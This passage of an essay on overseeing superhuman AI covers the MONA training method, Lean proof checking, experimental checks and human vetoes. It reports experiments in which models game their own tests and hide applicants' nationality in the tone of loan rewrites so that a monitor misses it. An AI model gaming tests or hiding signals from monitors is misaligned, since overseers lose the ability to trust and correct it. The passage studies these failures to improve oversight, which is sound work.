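Ordinary training favours the two strange plans equally, and MONA rejects both. The overseer can't tell the plans apart at the first step, so any method that relies on her foresight has to treat them alike.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on language models in two tasks. In one, a model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. The model was rewarded for writing correct tests, but nobody checked whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, it learned to write very easy tests and then a bad program that passed them. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote programs that did better on the researchers' separate tests.

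In the other task, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the new text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its rewrite, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged anything. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions.

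The monitor missed an error when it approved these summaries, as Kasparov did when he accepted Deep Blue's king move. MONA avoided the problem without improving the monitor, because training no longer rewarded the model for passing itself hidden information.

The method doesn't stop tricks that take only one step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write a program that contains the expected answers. An AI can also gain by making a bad step look good to the overseer.

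MONA also makes some good plans impossible to learn. Farquhar and colleagues write that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to achieve this way, because people didn't foresee its benefits. The loss on that move would have been small, since KataGo's developer thinks other moves were about as good, but it could be much larger over many moves. For example, a backgammon program trained only on moves that experts approved of in 1990 would probably have kept slotting.

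How much is lost depends on how the overseer judges each step. She can ask whether it would help her finish the task herself, which is safest but excludes any plan she couldn't carry out. She can ask whether it would help the AI finish the task, which allows more plans, since judging a plan is easier than producing one. She can also have the step studied at length before deciding. Redmond needed a day to change his mind about Lee's move 78, so longer study might lead her to approve good steps that she would reject at first sight.

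But she can't safely base her approval on what actually happens. In one version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model finished the task, the score for its decision served as the approval, and the hidden signals came back. A backgammon rollout works in a similar way, but its score is the real result of a game, while a high score in the loan experiment could result from the hidden signals.

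In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the AI systems of the time, because the risks were limited and better monitoring was enough. They intended it for systems with strongly superhuman abilities, whose plans people could no longer assess.

### Fields with an independent check

In some fields people can check an AI's answer without relying on its judgement or an expert's, as they can with a tablebase. If an AI writes a mathematical proof in the formal language Lean, a small program can check every step against the rules of logic. This check is routine even if the proof took years to find.

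In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with formal proofs in Lean. OpenAI acknowledges that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Mathematicians have to check those results by reading the arguments, and they may reject a correct argument or miss a mistake, as Go players do when judging a program's moves.

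Even when the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, a person has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Suppose someone wants to prove a claim about all even numbers above 2, but writes the condition so that no number satisfies it. Lean will accept a trivial proof, because no number can make the claim false. Proving the wrong statement is a small version of the problem of the wrong goal. But the person only has to check the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

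Experiments play a similar role in science. King describes Adam, a robot that proposed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and revised its estimates. A biologist who finds one of its hypotheses absurd can use the experimental result to judge it. Dharna and colleagues mention automated systems that proposed experiments that people first dismissed as impossible but later confirmed.

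In medicine and justice, this kind of check exists only for policies. A randomised trial can show that patients do better on average when doctors see a program's advice, but, like the result of a Go match, it can't show which individual recommendations were wrong.

### Who should have the last word

Under Article 14, a person should be able to overrule the AI in any case. This protects against blind spots that nobody has discovered yet, and it lets experts use information that the AI lacks. However, the hotel reviews suggest that people use this power badly when the AI is better than they are. Whether a veto is worthwhile depends largely on how often they would catch the worst errors. Suppose that over 100,000 cases a veto adds 1,000 ordinary errors, and that the AI makes one disastrous error as harmful as 2,000 ordinary ones. The veto is worthwhile only if the overseer has a better than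 even chance of stopping the disaster. A trained person would easily catch KataGo's ring errors but would struggle to spot the loan model's hidden signals.

Others would allow vetoes only in cases where people have shown that they improve the result. Agarwal and colleagues' policy of giving each X-ray to either the radiologist or the program is close to this. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* describes four ways of dividing decisions between algorithms and people, so there are options besides a full veto and full automation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a minority of judges beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it, and a court could try to learn which cases they chose. But restricting vetoes this way relies on past errors, so it gives no protection against a blind spot like KataGo's until someone has found it.

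An objection could also prompt an investigation. An overseer who thinks a recommendation is wrong would record why, and someone would then test it with a longer analysis, an independent program, a consistency check or a formal proof. Experts' views of unfamiliar moves often improved with analysis. Over time, the record would also show whose objections deserve attention. But an emergency patient can't wait for a review, and some of the tests can be gamed.

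Liang and colleagues have proposed a related training method in which overseers see a simulated outcome before they rate an AI's action. Farquhar and colleagues prefer ratings based on foresight, because an AI that learns from outcomes may find ways to make bad outcomes look good. This objection is strongest when the same tests both train the AI and check it. An institution could avoid part of the problem by keeping some tests out of training. It could also let a person delay any hard-to-undo action until those tests are finished.
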